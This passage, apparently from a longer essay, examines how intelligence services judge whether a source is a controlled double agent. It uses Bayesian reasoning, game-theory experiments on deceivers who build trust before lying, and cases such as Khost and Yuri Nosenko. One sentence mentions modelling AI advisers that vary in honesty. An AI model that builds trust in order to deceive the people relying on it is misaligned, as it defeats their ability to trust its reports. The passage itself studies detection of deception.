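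Even so, receivers made correct decisions about as often when the sender chose the card. They relied on how high the card was rather than on whether the claim was accurate, and usually rejected hands when the best card the sender could show was a 6 or lower. The receiver could learn a good deal from the visible card's value, and almost nothing from its accuracy, because a sender could lie about the hidden card but could not show a 9 he did not have. The value of an intelligence report may be similarly informative when giving it away would harm the controller.

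When receivers chose which card to check, they checked the higher claim about 65% of the time and the lower claim otherwise. If the card matched, they usually accepted, even when its value was fairly low. Burdea and colleagues suggest that choosing the card may have given receivers an illusion of control and made them too confident in the check. They also calculated how other strategies would have done against the senders' actual behaviour. Checking a card at random, which was harder for senders to anticipate, and accepting any claimed good hand if the card matched would have given correct decisions 79% of the time. Checking the higher claim and accepting only if it was true and at least 7 would have given 85%.

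The receivers in the game knew that every sender wanted them to accept, whereas an intelligence service does not know whether its source has a controller. Receivers also met a new, randomly chosen sender in each round, so no sender could build a record with one receiver and use it later. The experiment therefore shows how people select what others can check, but not how much trust a long run of successful checks would create.

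### Can a record be too good?

In the example with three hypotheses, a perfect record made it more likely that the source was controlled. It also raised the probability that he was genuine from 70% to 80%, so a service that knew nothing else would have been right to trust him somewhat more. The chickenfeed argument is a reason to give a true record little weight when judging loyalty, but it doesn't show that a true record is generally a bad sign.

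A true report could sometimes be evidence that a source is controlled. If genuine sources are right 90% of the time and controlled ones 95%, each true report slightly raises the probability of control. After about 36 in a row, the source is as likely to be controlled as genuine. A mistake would lower that probability. After nine true reports and one false one, the probability of control is about 10%, compared with 20% after ten true reports.

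*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses the same effect in police line-ups. In the earlier experiments it draws on, witnesses picked out a guilty suspect about half the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. Gunn and colleagues suppose that a small share of line-ups are so badly run that witnesses choose the suspect 90% of the time whether he is guilty or not. If this happens in 1% of line-ups, and guilt and innocence start out equally likely, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% certain. If it happens in only one line-up in ten thousand, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three. Witnesses usually disagree, so unanimity among many of them suggests that something is wrong with the line-up. Gunn and colleagues cite a precedent in the Talmud, where a defendant went free if every judge voted to convict him.

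The line-up calculation works because researchers have measured how often witnesses make mistakes. A service would need similar figures for genuine and controlled sources, and a difference as small as that between 90% and 95% can change the conclusion. True reports might even be evidence against control, since the Twenty Committee's agents sent reports that were only "mainly true". If controlled sources are right only 80% of the time, ten true reports lower the probability of control to 4%. A controller who learned that the other side distrusted perfect records could add a few harmless mistakes.

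He could also exploit that distrust more directly, by sending a true report that he expects the service to reject. People do sometimes deceive this way. In a 2009 experiment by Matthias Sutter, described in *Who's the deceiver?* (Blazquiz-Pulido, Polonio and Bilancini, 2024), senders advised receivers which of two options would pay them more. Sutter classified about 30% of the senders as telling the truth in the hope that the receiver would do the opposite. Blazquiz-Pulido and colleagues found in their own experiment that his method overcounts such people, since about 40% of those it identified seemed to be honest senders who expected others to distrust them.

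## When a deceiver spends the trust

A controller has to put effort into true reports and sometimes give away secrets in them, and he gains little until he uses the trust they build to tell a lie. If the receiving service discovers the lie, he may never be able to tell another, so he has to judge when to lie. A service that understood this problem would have some idea of when to be most careful.

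### Friends and enemies

Sobel (1985) modeled this choice mathematically in *A Theory of Credibility*. A receiver makes a series of decisions, some more important than others, and before each one she hears from an adviser who knows the relevant facts. The adviser is either a friend, who wants what she wants, or an enemy, who wants her to decide badly. She can learn which he is only from what he does, and after each decision she finds out whether he told her the truth.

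*An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2016) uses a version of the game with simple payoffs. In each round a fact *s* is either 0 or 1, with equal probability. The adviser knows *s* and reports either 0 or 1, and the receiver then guesses any number *a* from 0 to 1. In a round of weight *w*, she earns *w*(1 − (*a* − *s*)²) and an enemy earns *w*(*a* − *s*)². The two amounts add up to *w*, so the enemy gains whatever she loses. Friends always tell the truth.

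The receiver's best guess differs from the report by *q*, the probability that the report is false. If she thinks a report of 1 has a 10% chance of being false, she should guess 0.9. An enemy would then earn 0.01*w* if he had told the truth and 0.81*w* if he had lied. If she thinks the report is as likely to be false as true, she should guess 0.5, and the enemy earns *w*/4 whatever he says.

She revises her opinion of the adviser by Bayes' rule. If an enemy lies in a given round with probability *p*, a true report multiplies the odds that the adviser is a friend by 1/(1 − *p*). When enemies lie half the time, each true report doubles the odds. When every enemy tells the truth in a round, a true report doesn't change the odds. Friends never lie, so a lie shows her that the adviser is an enemy, and she ignores him from then on.

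An enemy who lies instead of telling the truth gains *w*(1 − *q*)² − *wq*² in the current round, which simplifies to *w*(1 − 2*q*). In exchange he gives up whatever he could have done later with her trust. So he should lie when

*w*(1 − 2*q*) > expected later earnings if she still trusts him − expected later earnings if she has found him out.

Suppose an enemy has the receiver's complete trust, two decisions remain, and he will keep her trust if he tells the truth about the first. If he lies about the first, he will gain only a quarter of the second decision's weight instead of all of it. He therefore does better to wait if the second decision is more than a third more important than the first.

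In Sobel's main result, an enemy behaves like a friend while his future opportunities are worth more than the present one. *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) paraphrases this as a partnership that lasts "until someone cashes in". Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) write that in the research that followed Sobel, advisers likewise build trust early, then destroy it by exploiting it. In their own model, a spy holds back from using what he has learned so that his target will think him ignorant and act more openly.

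### Why an enemy's honest phase helps the receiver

While an enemy builds trust, his reports are true and the receiver can act on them. Salonen and Wiberg show how much this can be worth with an example adapted from the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson. A board fills a post for one period at a time. It can appoint a dull candidate, worth 0.5 to it, or a capable one, worth 1 if he follows the policy the board likes and 0 if he follows the opposite policy. The board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the capable candidate shares its views, so if it were filling the post only once, it would choose the dull one.

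If the board fills the post five times, an opponent has a reason to behave well, because he wants to be appointed again. Salonen and Wiberg describe an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing his own, given his beliefs and what the others are doing. The opponent follows the board's policy for three periods, does so half the time in the fourth, and follows his own policy in the fifth. The board appoints him for the first four periods. If he has behaved well in all four, it is indifferent between the candidates in the fifth and chooses at random. Even when the capable candidate is an opponent, the board gets about 3.9 on average over the five periods, compared with 2.5 from the dull candidate.

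The board's opinion of him does not improve during the first three periods, because a supporter and an opponent would behave identically in them. It still thinks he is probably an opponent, but appoints him anyway because it expects him to behave well. An intelligence service could likewise benefit from a source's true reports for years without learning anything about his good faith. It may then start to mistake that benefit for evidence of loyalty.

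In this example, one betrayal does the board little harm because every period matters equally. If the last decision outweighed the rest, a betrayal at that point could harm the board more than all the earlier good behaviour had helped it.

Whoever sets the stakes can influence how long the good behaviour lasts. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, found that if two parties' interests may conflict badly, the best arrangement is to begin with small stakes and raise them over time. The worse the possible conflict, the smaller the first stakes should be and the faster they should grow. In their model, the party with hidden motives receives the advice, so the result applies to spies only by analogy. But a service that began by asking a source about minor matters would give a controller a similar reason to keep him honest, while leading up to the question on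 which a lie would benefit the controller most.

### When honest advisers make mistakes

In Sobel's model, an enemy can lie only once because a friend is never wrong. Benabou and Laroque drop this assumption in *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets*. They consider insiders who can profit by making misleading announcements about an asset. Because inside information is imperfect, an honest insider is sometimes wrong, so a false announcement doesn't prove dishonesty. An opportunist can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out".

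Illustrative numbers show how much difference mistakes make. Suppose an honest source's reports are true 90% of the time. An enemy has equally good information but deliberately reverses one report in five, so 26% of his reports are false. A false report is then 2.6 times as likely to come from the enemy as from the honest source, while a true report is only about 1.2 times as likely to come from the honest source. Five true reports are enough to offset one false one. The enemy still loses credibility over time, provided the receiver keeps count and knows roughly how often enemies lie. But it would typically take more than twenty reports for the odds that he is honest to fall to a tenth of their starting value, whereas in Sobel's model a single lie would end his credibility.

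This fits the Abwehr better than Sobel's model does, because its officers attributed their agents' false reports to honest mistakes. A similar confusion can arise with AI advisers. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models them as varying in both honesty and ability.

Benabou and Laroque conclude that if the public cannot easily verify whether insiders are truthful, restricting their trading may be necessary. Such a rule would reduce what an insider could gain by deceiving people, so the public would depend less on his reputation. A receiving service rarely has this option. It can stop paying a source it distrusts, but it has little influence over what the source's controller hopes to gain.

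### Twenty rounds in a Paris laboratory

Ettinger and Jehiel wanted to know whether people build trust in order to exploit it, and whether the people they deceive expect it. The final version of their study covers 417 participants, mostly undergraduates at a Paris university. In the basic version of the experiment, ten players were receivers and eight were hostile senders, with the payoffs described above. Two computers played friendly senders and always told the truth. The software paired receivers with senders for five games of twenty rounds each, changing the pairs between games. The fifth round of each game counted five times as much as any other.

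After every round, the receiver learned whether the report had been true. She knew from the start that a fifth of the senders were truthful machines and that the human senders lied about half the time. Nobody told her that the humans earned money by misleading her. Each human sender had to tell nine, ten or eleven lies over the twenty rounds but could choose when. Ettinger and Jehiel imposed this quota because they wanted to study the timing of lies, not whether people dislike lying.

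If receivers understand the game, hostile senders cannot all tell the truth for four rounds and lie in the fifth. If they did, receivers would believe everything for four rounds, when hostile senders would earn nothing, and then put the chance of a lie in the fifth round at 80%. A hostile sender would earn only 0.2 points over the five rounds, when he could have earned 3 by lying at the start. In equilibrium, therefore, hostile senders must spread out their first lies so that lying early earns as much as lying late. Nearly half would lie in the first round, and only 14% would hold out until the fifth. A receiver who had heard only the truth would put the chance of a lie at about 8% in the fourth round and 35% in the fifth.

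Such a receiver would lose very little to a hostile sender. Over the first five rounds he would earn about 2.4 points from her, hardly more than the 2.25 he would earn if she knew from the start that he was hostile. Her caution would lose her more with an honest sender, when she would earn about 8.1 of a possible 9 points because she could not safely believe everything he told her.

The students behaved differently. In the basic version, 28% of hostile senders told the truth for four rounds and lied in the fifth, twice the equilibrium figure. The tactic also paid. Senders who used it earned 3.61 points on average over the first five rounds, while those who lied earlier earned 2.92. In equilibrium the two would have earned the same. Ettinger and Jehiel also ran the game with various changes:

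| Version of the game | Hostile senders who would wait for the fifth round in equilibrium | Hostile senders who did |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 14% | 28% |
| 10% of senders always truthful, instead of 20% | 7.5% | 25% |
| Fifth round counts ten times as much, instead of five | 18% | 19% |
| Receivers know what hostile senders earn | 14% | 19% |
| Game ends after the fifth round | 14% | 5% |

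When the stakes went up, the figure fell from its level in the basic version to the 19% in the third row. The equilibrium theory predicted a rise, so the 19% supports it less than it seems to. Ettinger and Jehiel suggest that the larger stakes drew receivers' attention to the fifth round and made senders less confident of fooling them.

After four true reports, receivers acted, on average, as if the fifth had a 29% chance of being false, when the real chance was about half. They were more likely to be facing a human who had been waiting to lie than a truthful machine, and almost no human sender told the truth in all five rounds. The receiver's trust kept growing through the key fifth round in 57% of these cases, and grew for four rounds and then dropped in the fifth in only 24%. The cautious receivers had expected earnings of 6.95 points over the five rounds, against 6.15 for the trusting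 ones.

### Knowing how often people lie, but not when

Ettinger and Jehiel explain these results by supposing that about three-quarters of the players reasoned coarsely. A coarse receiver knows that human senders lie half the time overall and assumes they are equally likely to lie in every round, so each true report doubles the odds that she is dealing with a machine. Her estimate of the chance of a lie starts at 40% and falls to 33%, 25%, 17% and finally 10% in the key round, when a clever enemy is most likely to lie.

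She applies Bayes' rule correctly but to the wrong model of her opponent. She treats four true reports as four separate pieces of evidence, but if the enemy had planned to wait, all four followed from one decision. An intelligence service makes the same mistake if it applies the overall rate of false reports from controlled sources equally to every report.

A coarse receiver's trust helps her at first. Over the first four rounds, she earns 3.64 points from an enemy's true reports, compared with 3 if she had ignored him. Then he lies in the key round, and she earns 0.95 points instead of 3.75. This loss of 2.8 points is much larger than the 0.64 she gained from his true reports.

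In this account, coarse senders do not realise that a lie now will affect whether the receiver believes them later, so they lie at random. The other quarter of senders see the connection and wait until the fifth round to lie. Together with the few coarse senders who follow the same pattern by chance, they should make up 27% of hostile senders, close to the 28% observed.

Ettinger and Jehiel chose the figure of a quarter to fit the basic version, so this close match is a weak test. About the same share of receivers were cautious in the key round, and the prediction held up when there were fewer truthful machines. Both results are better evidence. Ettinger and Jehiel also reported in their 2016 paper that people behaved much the same when senders had no quota of lies, so the quota probably does not explain the result.

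The theory fails when the game stops after the fifth round. Hostile senders then had no later rounds to worry about, yet only 5% of them waited until the end to lie. Most seem to have chosen between truth and lies more or less at random. Ettinger and Jehiel cannot fully explain this, but suggest that people may reason differently in a simpler game.

Players learned mainly by falling for the tactic. In the last two games of the basic version, 30% of the receivers who had fallen for it before were cautious in the key round, compared with 3% of those who had not. Players learned faster when they knew what hostile senders earned. Senders who used the tactic earned significantly more than other senders in the first two games of the basic version, but not from the third game on.

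Such learning may be slower in intelligence work. A player in the experiment found out within minutes that she had believed a lie, whereas most of the Abwehr's officers found out only after the war, if at all. Ettinger and Jehiel also point out that novices are always replacing experienced people, so there will usually be someone who has never encountered the tactic.

### The meeting at Khost

Humam al-Balawi, the Khost bomber, used all the trust he had earned in a single attack. If his reports led the CIA to militants, as officials said, the agency benefited from his honest phase, as a receiver would in Sobel's model. His standing then helped him get a meeting inside the base.

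A suicide bomber can attack only once, so he has reason to wait for the best opportunity he expects to get. The meeting brought a group of officers within Balawi's reach. He also had some influence over its timing, since he was dictating the terms, as LaBonte had complained.

Everyone in the Paris experiment knew that the fifth round was the important one, whereas at Khost only Balawi, the deceiver, knew which occasion was important. The officers hoped to learn how to find Zawahiri, and would presumably have scrutinized anything Balawi said about Zawahiri's location. But their most important decision was how carefully to guard against Balawi himself, and they may not have seen that as a decision about whether to believe a report. If Panetta's later account is right, the officers who relaxed security had judged Balawi's intentions by his record of accurate reports.

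### Can a double agent last?

Galiani and Mettola La Giglia (2026), in *Le Bureau des Légendes*, argue that patience is harder for a deceiver than the models so far make it look, and that double agents are bound to fail in the end. They model a mole whom two rival agencies both force to work for them. He survives as a double agent only while each agency's beliefs about him stay within certain limits. Galiani and Mettola La Giglia prove that such an arrangement can exist but cannot last.

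Part of the reason is that the organisation he is deceiving keeps learning about him. A disloyal mole puts a different amount of effort into his work for it than a loyal one does. It learns faster because it can trace some events back to him, so using him gradually exposes him. The risks also add up over time. If, for example, a double agent had a 5% chance of being caught each month, he would have less than a 5% chance of lasting five years.

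The model also assumes the game has a last period. Cooperation breaks down in that period because nobody has a future relationship to protect. Players who foresee this have less reason to cooperate in the period before, and so on back towards the beginning. Expected survival also falls exponentially as the number of rival agencies rises.

Sobel's receiver also uses Bayes' rule, but she reaches a different conclusion because she sees only whether each report is true. If an enemy tells the truth exactly as a friend would, she can't learn which one she is dealing with. In Galiani and Mettola La Giglia's model, disloyalty leaves traces even when the reports look good. If a real double agent leaves such traces and the receiving service looks for them, the risk of detection grows the longer his controller waits to deceive it, but waiting doesn't add that risk if the service looks only at his accuracy.

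The result covers fewer cases because it assumes that both agencies coerce the agent. Garbo offered his services to the British, and Balawi seems to have believed in al-Qaeda's cause. A controller may be able to rely more on such men than on a mole trying to satisfy two masters out of fear. Garbo was also in Britain, where the Germans could not watch or punish him, and he lasted for years. But Masterman doubted whether the British system could have outlived 1944, so these favourable conditions may only have delayed its collapse.

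A controller may need only to delay discovery until the receiving service makes the decision he is waiting for. The service therefore has good reason to postpone decisions that would be disastrous if the source were false, and to use the time to look for evidence other than the source's reports. Balawi was a source for less than a year, and the Jordanian officer's warning about him came only in the last month.

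## How much a costly truth proves

In the Nottingham card experiment, receivers learned more from the value of the visible card than from the sender's accuracy about it. Intelligence officers answer the argument from chickenfeed in a similar way. They judge a source's good faith by considering whether a controller would have been willing to give away what the source reported, which is called the cost test. Few hostile services would do themselves the harm of exposing several of their own agents to make a dangle look genuine.

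Western services relied on it heavily during the Cold War. Paul Redmond, a former CIA chief of counterintelligence whom Orleans quotes, explains that a service running a source in a place like Moscow often had no agent inside the KGB who could warn it of a deception. It had to judge the source by the value of his information, whether other sources confirmed it, and how the case had begun.

### The price in numbers

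Suppose a service thinks there is a 20% chance that a source is under a controller, as it did after ten true reports in the earlier example. The source then identifies an important spy for the other side in the service's own government. The service estimates that a genuine source would deliver such a secret with probability 0.30, since many never come across one, and that a controller would release it with probability 0.05. The likelihood ratio is 0.30 / 0.05 = 6, which raises the odds that the source is genuine from 4:1 to 24:1. This one report therefore lowers the probability of control from 20% to 4%.

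The result depends on the figure for the controller:

| Chance that a controller would release the item | Likelihood ratio | Probability of control afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30 | 1% |
| 0.05 | 6 | 4% |
| 0.15 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.25 | 1.2 | 17% |
| 0.30 | 1 | 20% |

The report and the harm it does are the same in every row. If the controller would release such an item with probability 0.25, the service has learned almost nothing about the source's loyalty, even though it has caught a spy. The service can therefore rely on this test only as far as it knows what losses the controller will accept.

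A service that is unsure how likely a controller is to give up a costly truth cannot settle whether a source is controlled simply by waiting for more such reports. Suppose it thinks 0.05 and 0.25 are equally likely to be the right probability. The average is 0.15, so the first costly report lowers the probability of control to 11%. A second lowers it only to about 8%, whereas a service certain of the 0.05 figure would be down to less than 1%. The second report adds little because the first has already shown that the controller, if there is one, is probably the kind more willing to give up costly truths, and so might well do it again.

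A controller should be willing to release an item when he expects to gain more from the resulting trust than he loses by giving the item up. How much he will give up therefore depends on what he wants the trust for, which the receiving service usually does not know. The service may also misjudge his loss. For example, a spy whom the source betrays may already have lost access to secrets or been betrayed by an earlier defector. Sometimes one part of a government releases the item and another part bears the loss.

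### Why KGB officers were reluctant to pay

By the 1980s the KGB seems to have been reluctant to release the kind of true material that a deception usually needs to get started. Orleans describes this as an institutional bias and traces it to two fears. Officers feared that if they approved a release, a superior might later decide the information had been too sensitive and punish them. The KGB also feared that a dangle carrying secrets valuable enough to earn a large reward in the West might take the reward and stay there.

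After his arrest, Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who began selling secrets to the KGB in 1985, described the first fear. He said nobody in the Soviet military would sign for the release of even a worthless document, because the signer might be brought before "some Stalinlike tribunal" months later and shot. Ames knew a lot about Soviet double agents, but he was describing other people's fears and may have exaggerated them.

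If he was right, the cost test is stronger than the KGB's overall interests would suggest. Even a release that would benefit the service might not happen, because the officer who signed for it would take the risk and others would get much of the credit.

The same caution could expose a dangle. According to Orleans, dangles who really worked inside the KGB usually claimed only "peripheral or infrequent access" to what the other side most wanted to know. A service can therefore learn something when a source never delivers a costly report. With the original figures of 0.30 and 0.05, if a source had the chance to deliver one and didn't, the probability of control would rise from 20% to about 25%. This is weak evidence, because most genuine sources would not have delivered one either.

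CIA officers also came to believe that the KGB never sent its own staff officers as dangles, a belief the KGB later exploited.

### What controllers have paid

Begoum, writing in 1962, thought the Soviet services were more generous with true information, though he gave no example of a sacrifice at that point. He may have been describing an earlier, bolder period, or overestimating his opponent's patience and cunning. Two cases from the Second World War are more specific.

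The first concerns the Red Orchestra, the German name for a group of Soviet intelligence networks in occupied Europe. During 1942 the Germans captured several of the networks' radio operators in Western Europe, and then two of their leaders, Leopold Trepper and Anatoly Gurevich. They used the captured radios to send messages to Moscow as if the networks were still free, a practice called a playback. They hoped to catch more agents and to sow distrust between the Soviet Union and its Western allies.

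Moscow kept asking precise questions about German divisions in France and Belgium, and the Germans could not answer convincingly without revealing where some of their troops were. Army commanders in the west objected, much as a British army command had complained about the "danegeld" of good information. The Gestapo team running the playback still got enough true material to continue for well over a year. A controller may therefore give away real military secrets in wartime, even when the commanders whose secrets they are object.

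A deceiver may also give up true information and gain nothing. Trepper claimed in his memoir, *The Great Game*, that he had smuggled a warning to Moscow early in 1943 with the help of French Communists. If he did, Soviet intelligence spent much of the playback collecting true reports through a channel it knew the Germans controlled.

The other case may have involved a far larger sacrifice. Late in 1941 the NKVD, a predecessor of the KGB, sent Alexander Demyanov across the German lines, posing as a member of a monarchist group that wanted Germany to win. The Abwehr trained him, code-named him "Max" and sent him back to spy on the Red Army. He then radioed the Abwehr what the NKVD gave him.

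Pavel Sudoplatov, who ran the operation, wrote in his 1994 memoir *Special Tasks* that in early November 1942 Max warned the Germans of a coming offensive near Rzhev, west of Moscow. The Red Army attacked there on 25 November, six days after launching its counter-offensive at Stalingrad. The Germans held their positions, and the attackers lost more than 200,000 men killed, wounded or missing. Sudoplatov wrote that Moscow had betrayed its own offensive to keep German attention and reserves away from Stalingrad, and that Georgy Zhukov, the general who oversaw the attack at Rzhev, never knew about the leak.

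If Sudoplatov was right, Stalin's government would have given the Germans almost any true information, however many Soviet soldiers died as a result. He was in a position to know, and sacrificing soldiers for a larger purpose would have been consistent with how that government behaved. It would also have made some military sense, because German divisions that stayed near Rzhev could not fight at Stalingrad.

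The historian David Glantz argues instead in *Zhukov's Greatest Defeat* (1999) that the Soviet command fully intended the Rzhev offensive to succeed and gave it forces comparable to those at Stalingrad. A government that wanted an attack to succeed would have had little reason to warn the enemy about it.

The Germans also had other signs of the build-up, so it is hard to say how much Max's warning added. The name also causes confusion, because the Abwehr used "Max" for another stream of reports about the Red Army. Those reports came through Richard Kauder, who worked from Sofia, and historians have long disputed where he got them. Sudoplatov was also describing his own triumph in old age, and historians strongly objected to other claims in his memoir, about American atomic scientists.

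The NKVD may instead have sent the warning expecting the Germans to discover the preparations anyway. The warning would then resemble the British agents' reports about army units the Germans had already identified, and the Soviets would have sacrificed much less by sending it than the casualties suggest. The dispute is too unsettled to support a confident estimate of how much Moscow would sacrifice. Even if Sudoplatov's version is true, Stalin made that sacrifice in a war for survival, with an entire German army to trap at Stalingrad. A peacetime service that wanted to protect one spy would have had less reason to give up so much.

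### What Yuri Nosenko gave

The CIA's longest argument about what an adversary would sacrifice to make a deception work concerned Yuri Nosenko, an officer in the part of the KGB that worked against foreigners inside the Soviet Union. Nosenko offered information to the CIA in June 1962, while he was in Geneva watching over a Soviet delegation at disarmament talks. Tennent Bagley, one of the CIA officers who met him there, later became his chief accuser.

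Nosenko returned to Geneva in January 1964 and defected early the next month, about ten weeks after President Kennedy's assassination. He now said that he had reviewed the KGB's file on the assassin, Lee Harvey Oswald, who had once lived in the Soviet Union, and that the KGB had never wanted to use Oswald.

Some of Nosenko's information looked damaging to the KGB. He described microphones hidden in the American embassy in Moscow, and in 1964 technicians found more than forty in the walls. One of his leads pointed to John Vassall, a clerk at the British Admiralty whom the KGB had blackmailed into spying. Another pointed to Robert Lee Johnson, an American sergeant who had given the KGB access to secret documents passing through a courier station near Paris. The authorities arrested both men.

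Nosenko also named 146 staff members of the KGB's foreign-intelligence arm, according to a 1960s CIA study published by The Black Vault, an online archive of declassified documents. The CIA had already identified 103 of them, and most of the others were new to it. If he was a dangle, the KGB lost little by giving up those 103 names, and the CIA learned from them mainly that he was accurate.

He had much less to offer on other subjects. The same study notes that he had no information about Soviet chemical and biological weapons or about Soviet aims at the disarmament talks. A CIA memorandum of 25 March 1964 described his "positive intelligence" as "practically nil". The term covers matters such as Soviet policy and military strength, rather than spies. The memorandum argued that such a small contribution from a man of his background cast doubt on his good faith even without any other evidence.

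Another officer rejected these statements in an internal rebuttal, also at The Black Vault. He wrote that only three people in the CIA's clandestine service had the background to make such a judgement, and that nobody had consulted them. The disagreement was about how likely a genuine source was to know such things, which is the other half of the likelihood ratio. An officer who spent his career watching foreigners in Moscow might know a lot about hidden microphones but almost nothing about weapons.

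### Why no gift could clear him

James Angleton, who ran CIA counterintelligence from 1954 to 1974, believed that the KGB had penetrated the agency and was using what it learned there to deceive the West on a large scale. He came to believe that virtually every major Soviet defector or volunteer was a provocation, according to a CIA article by Barry Royden, a former officer. He made an exception for Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB major who had defected in December 1961. Golitsyn warned that the KGB would send false defectors after him to discredit what he had said.

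Six months later Nosenko appeared. Some of his information covered the same cases as Golitsyn's, often with a more innocent explanation. Bagley had believed him in Geneva but changed his mind after returning to headquarters and reading Golitsyn's reports.

The officers who shared Angleton's view thought the KGB was protecting a spy inside the CIA, and perhaps much else, and might give up almost anything to do so. Richards Heuer, a CIA officer who later studied the dispute, observed that to people who believed in the plot, the value of Nosenko's information measured only "the magnitude of the deception to come".

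This is partly reasonable, because a controller with more to gain should be willing to give up more. But very large deceptions are presumably rare, which a service has to take into account. Suppose only one controlled source in twenty belongs to a plot so important that the controller would release the valuable item with probability 0.25. For the other nineteen, the probability is 0.05. If the starting probability of control is again 20%, the item lowers it to about 5%, hardly more than the 4% in the original example. To remain as suspicious as before, the service would have to assume that nearly every controlled source was part of such a plot and that his controller would give up valuable secrets about as readily as a genuine source would. Angleton's staff relied heavily on Golitsyn for their belief in such a plot.

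In April 1964 the CIA imprisoned Nosenko, first in the attic of a house near Washington and then in a windowless concrete cell built for the purpose. He spent more than three years in solitary confinement. Under interrogation he admitted exaggerating his rank and inventing a telegram recalling him to Moscow, which he had used to persuade the CIA to let him defect at once. He never confessed to working under KGB control.

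In February 1967 the officers who doubted him completed a case against him of about a thousand pages. The CIA's Office of Security then reviewed the evidence and decided in his favour. In October 1968 the agency accepted that he was genuine and later employed him as a consultant.

John Hart, a retired CIA officer, re-examined the affair in a December 1976 study for the CIA. The agency later released part of it as *Impact of the "Monster Plot" on CIA's Positive Intelligence and CI Missions*. "Monster Plot" was the agency's nickname for Angleton's theory. In a chapter on methodology and leadership, Hart criticised the earlier investigators for mistranslation, leaving out evidence and deliberately misusing the polygraph. He also found that the clandestine service had no written criteria for deciding whether a Soviet defector was genuine.

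In 1978 Hart appeared before the House Select Committee on Assassinations to give the CIA's official position on the case. He defended Nosenko's good faith but said he would not use Nosenko's testimony about Oswald, because he found it incredible. The committee concluded that Nosenko had lied about Oswald. These judgements are compatible, because a genuine defector may exaggerate what he knows or make things up. Officers who treated each falsehood as a sign of KGB control confused accuracy with good faith.

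### Heuer's five paths

Heuer explained how experienced officers could reach opposite conclusions in *Nosenko: Five Paths to Judgment*, which he wrote for the CIA's journal in 1987. In his view, Nosenko's supporters and detractors had largely ignored each other's arguments because they were using different criteria. He identified five approaches:

| Approach | Evidence in Nosenko's case | Conclusion |
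|---|---|---|
| Motive | The KGB had reasons to discredit Golitsyn and to deny any connection with Oswald | Controlled |
| Anomalies and inconsistencies | False rank, invented telegram, contradictions about his career | Controlled |
| Litmus test: comparison with a source already considered reliable | He contradicted Golitsyn; later defectors supported him | Controlled if Golitsyn is the standard, genuine if later defectors are |
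| Cost accounting | Microphones, espionage cases and leads to KGB agents in several countries | Genuine |
| Predictive test: comparison with what the theory of deception implies will happen | The evidence that a plot should have produced did not appear | Genuine |

Heuer concluded that Nosenko was genuine. The approaches that suggested he was not had weaknesses that would apply in other cases too. Almost any hostile service has a motive to deceive, so a motive is a reason to consider deception but poor evidence that it has happened. A motive for sending somebody is also not evidence that this particular man was sent.

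Anomalies are more specific, but an officer needs to know how many to expect in a genuine defector's story. Frightened people with something to sell often lie about themselves. A KGB team preparing Nosenko as a dangle would probably have made sure he knew his own rank, so some of his mistakes could even count in his favour. Taken too far, that argument would turn every contradiction into evidence for him, just as believers in the plot treated all the valuable information he gave as evidence against him.

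The litmus test moves the problem to another source. Hart complained that Angleton's followers trusted Golitsyn "to the nth degree" although the CIA had never tested him psychologically. Once they used Golitsyn as the standard, Nosenko could pass only by agreeing with him, and Golitsyn had predicted that Nosenko would be false.

Heuer calls the cost test "cost accounting." The FBI had developed a list of espionage cases from Nosenko's information. His supporters thought the KGB would never have given these up willingly, so they concluded that the contradictions in his story must have some explanation other than KGB control. Other Soviet sources had also vouched for him. If he was controlled, presumably some of them were too, and the KGB would also have sacrificed everything they had given away.

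The predictive approach has an advantage over the other four, because even a controller who knows how the other side judges its sources cannot easily arrange everything that happens over the next twenty years. If Nosenko had been part of a vast plot, later defectors should have known something about it, and investigators should have found the spy he was protecting. But the test took many years, and the CIA had to decide much sooner what to do with Nosenko.

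### Bagley's dissent

Bagley never accepted the verdict. After the Cold War he talked with almost twenty veterans of Soviet-bloc intelligence services, and in *Spy Wars* (2007) he argued that the KGB had sent Nosenko after all. He thought the KGB had lost very little through the information Nosenko gave, so he did not have to assume that it would accept unlimited losses.

Golitsyn had already given the West a lead to Vassall, and he knew about microphones in the embassy. After he defected, the KGB had to assume that he had revealed whatever he knew. Johnson had lost his access to the courier station by the time Nosenko gave the lead that pointed to him. On this reading, the KGB was giving away secrets it had already lost or no longer needed.

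Bagley thought the KGB was protecting something more important in exchange. Pyotr Popov, a Soviet military intelligence officer, had spied for the CIA until the KGB caught him in the late 1950s. Nosenko said the KGB had discovered Popov through routine surveillance, when it saw an American diplomat post a letter to him. Bagley believed that someone on the American side had betrayed Popov earlier, and that Nosenko's story was meant to keep the CIA from looking for the traitor.

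This is a better answer to the cost test than Angleton's, because investigators can check it gift by gift, finding out when Johnson lost his access and what Golitsyn had said about Vassall. But even if Bagley was right about every gift, he would have shown only that the gifts were weak evidence of good faith. This is like raising the controller's figure in the numerical example from 0.05 to 0.25, after which the probability of control still falls slightly. Bagley needed the contradictions in Nosenko's story and the testimony of the veterans to show that Nosenko was a dangle.

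The testimony is difficult to weigh. Retired officers of a service that specialised in deception may have reasons to claim a success, and others, including former KGB general Oleg Kalugin, regarded Nosenko as a real traitor. Hart is not neutral about Bagley either. He called Bagley a "master of the grandiose non sequitur" and wrote after Angleton's departure, when the agency had already accepted Nosenko. The official verdict is probably right, mainly because no independent evidence of the plot emerged, but Bagley's objection to giving full weight to everything Nosenko revealed still has some force.

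### The cost of unlimited suspicion

A consistent sceptic must be able to say what would make him less suspicious. In the original example, a costly report lowers the probability of control from 20% to 4%, and its absence raises it to about 25%. The service expects such a report a quarter of the time, so the average of the two results, weighted by how often each occurs, is exactly 20%. The rules of probability require this average to equal the starting probability, so if finding some evidence would raise the service's suspicion, failing to find it must lower that suspicion at least a little.

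The officers who doubted Nosenko seem to have broken this rule. They counted his meagre reporting on Soviet policy against him, and they took his valuable reports about spies only as evidence of how much the KGB was hiding. Hart describes a technique called "mirror reading". He found no definition of it in the thousands of pages that Bagley and his staff left behind, but he guessed that it had originally meant taking a defector's statements to indicate their opposite.

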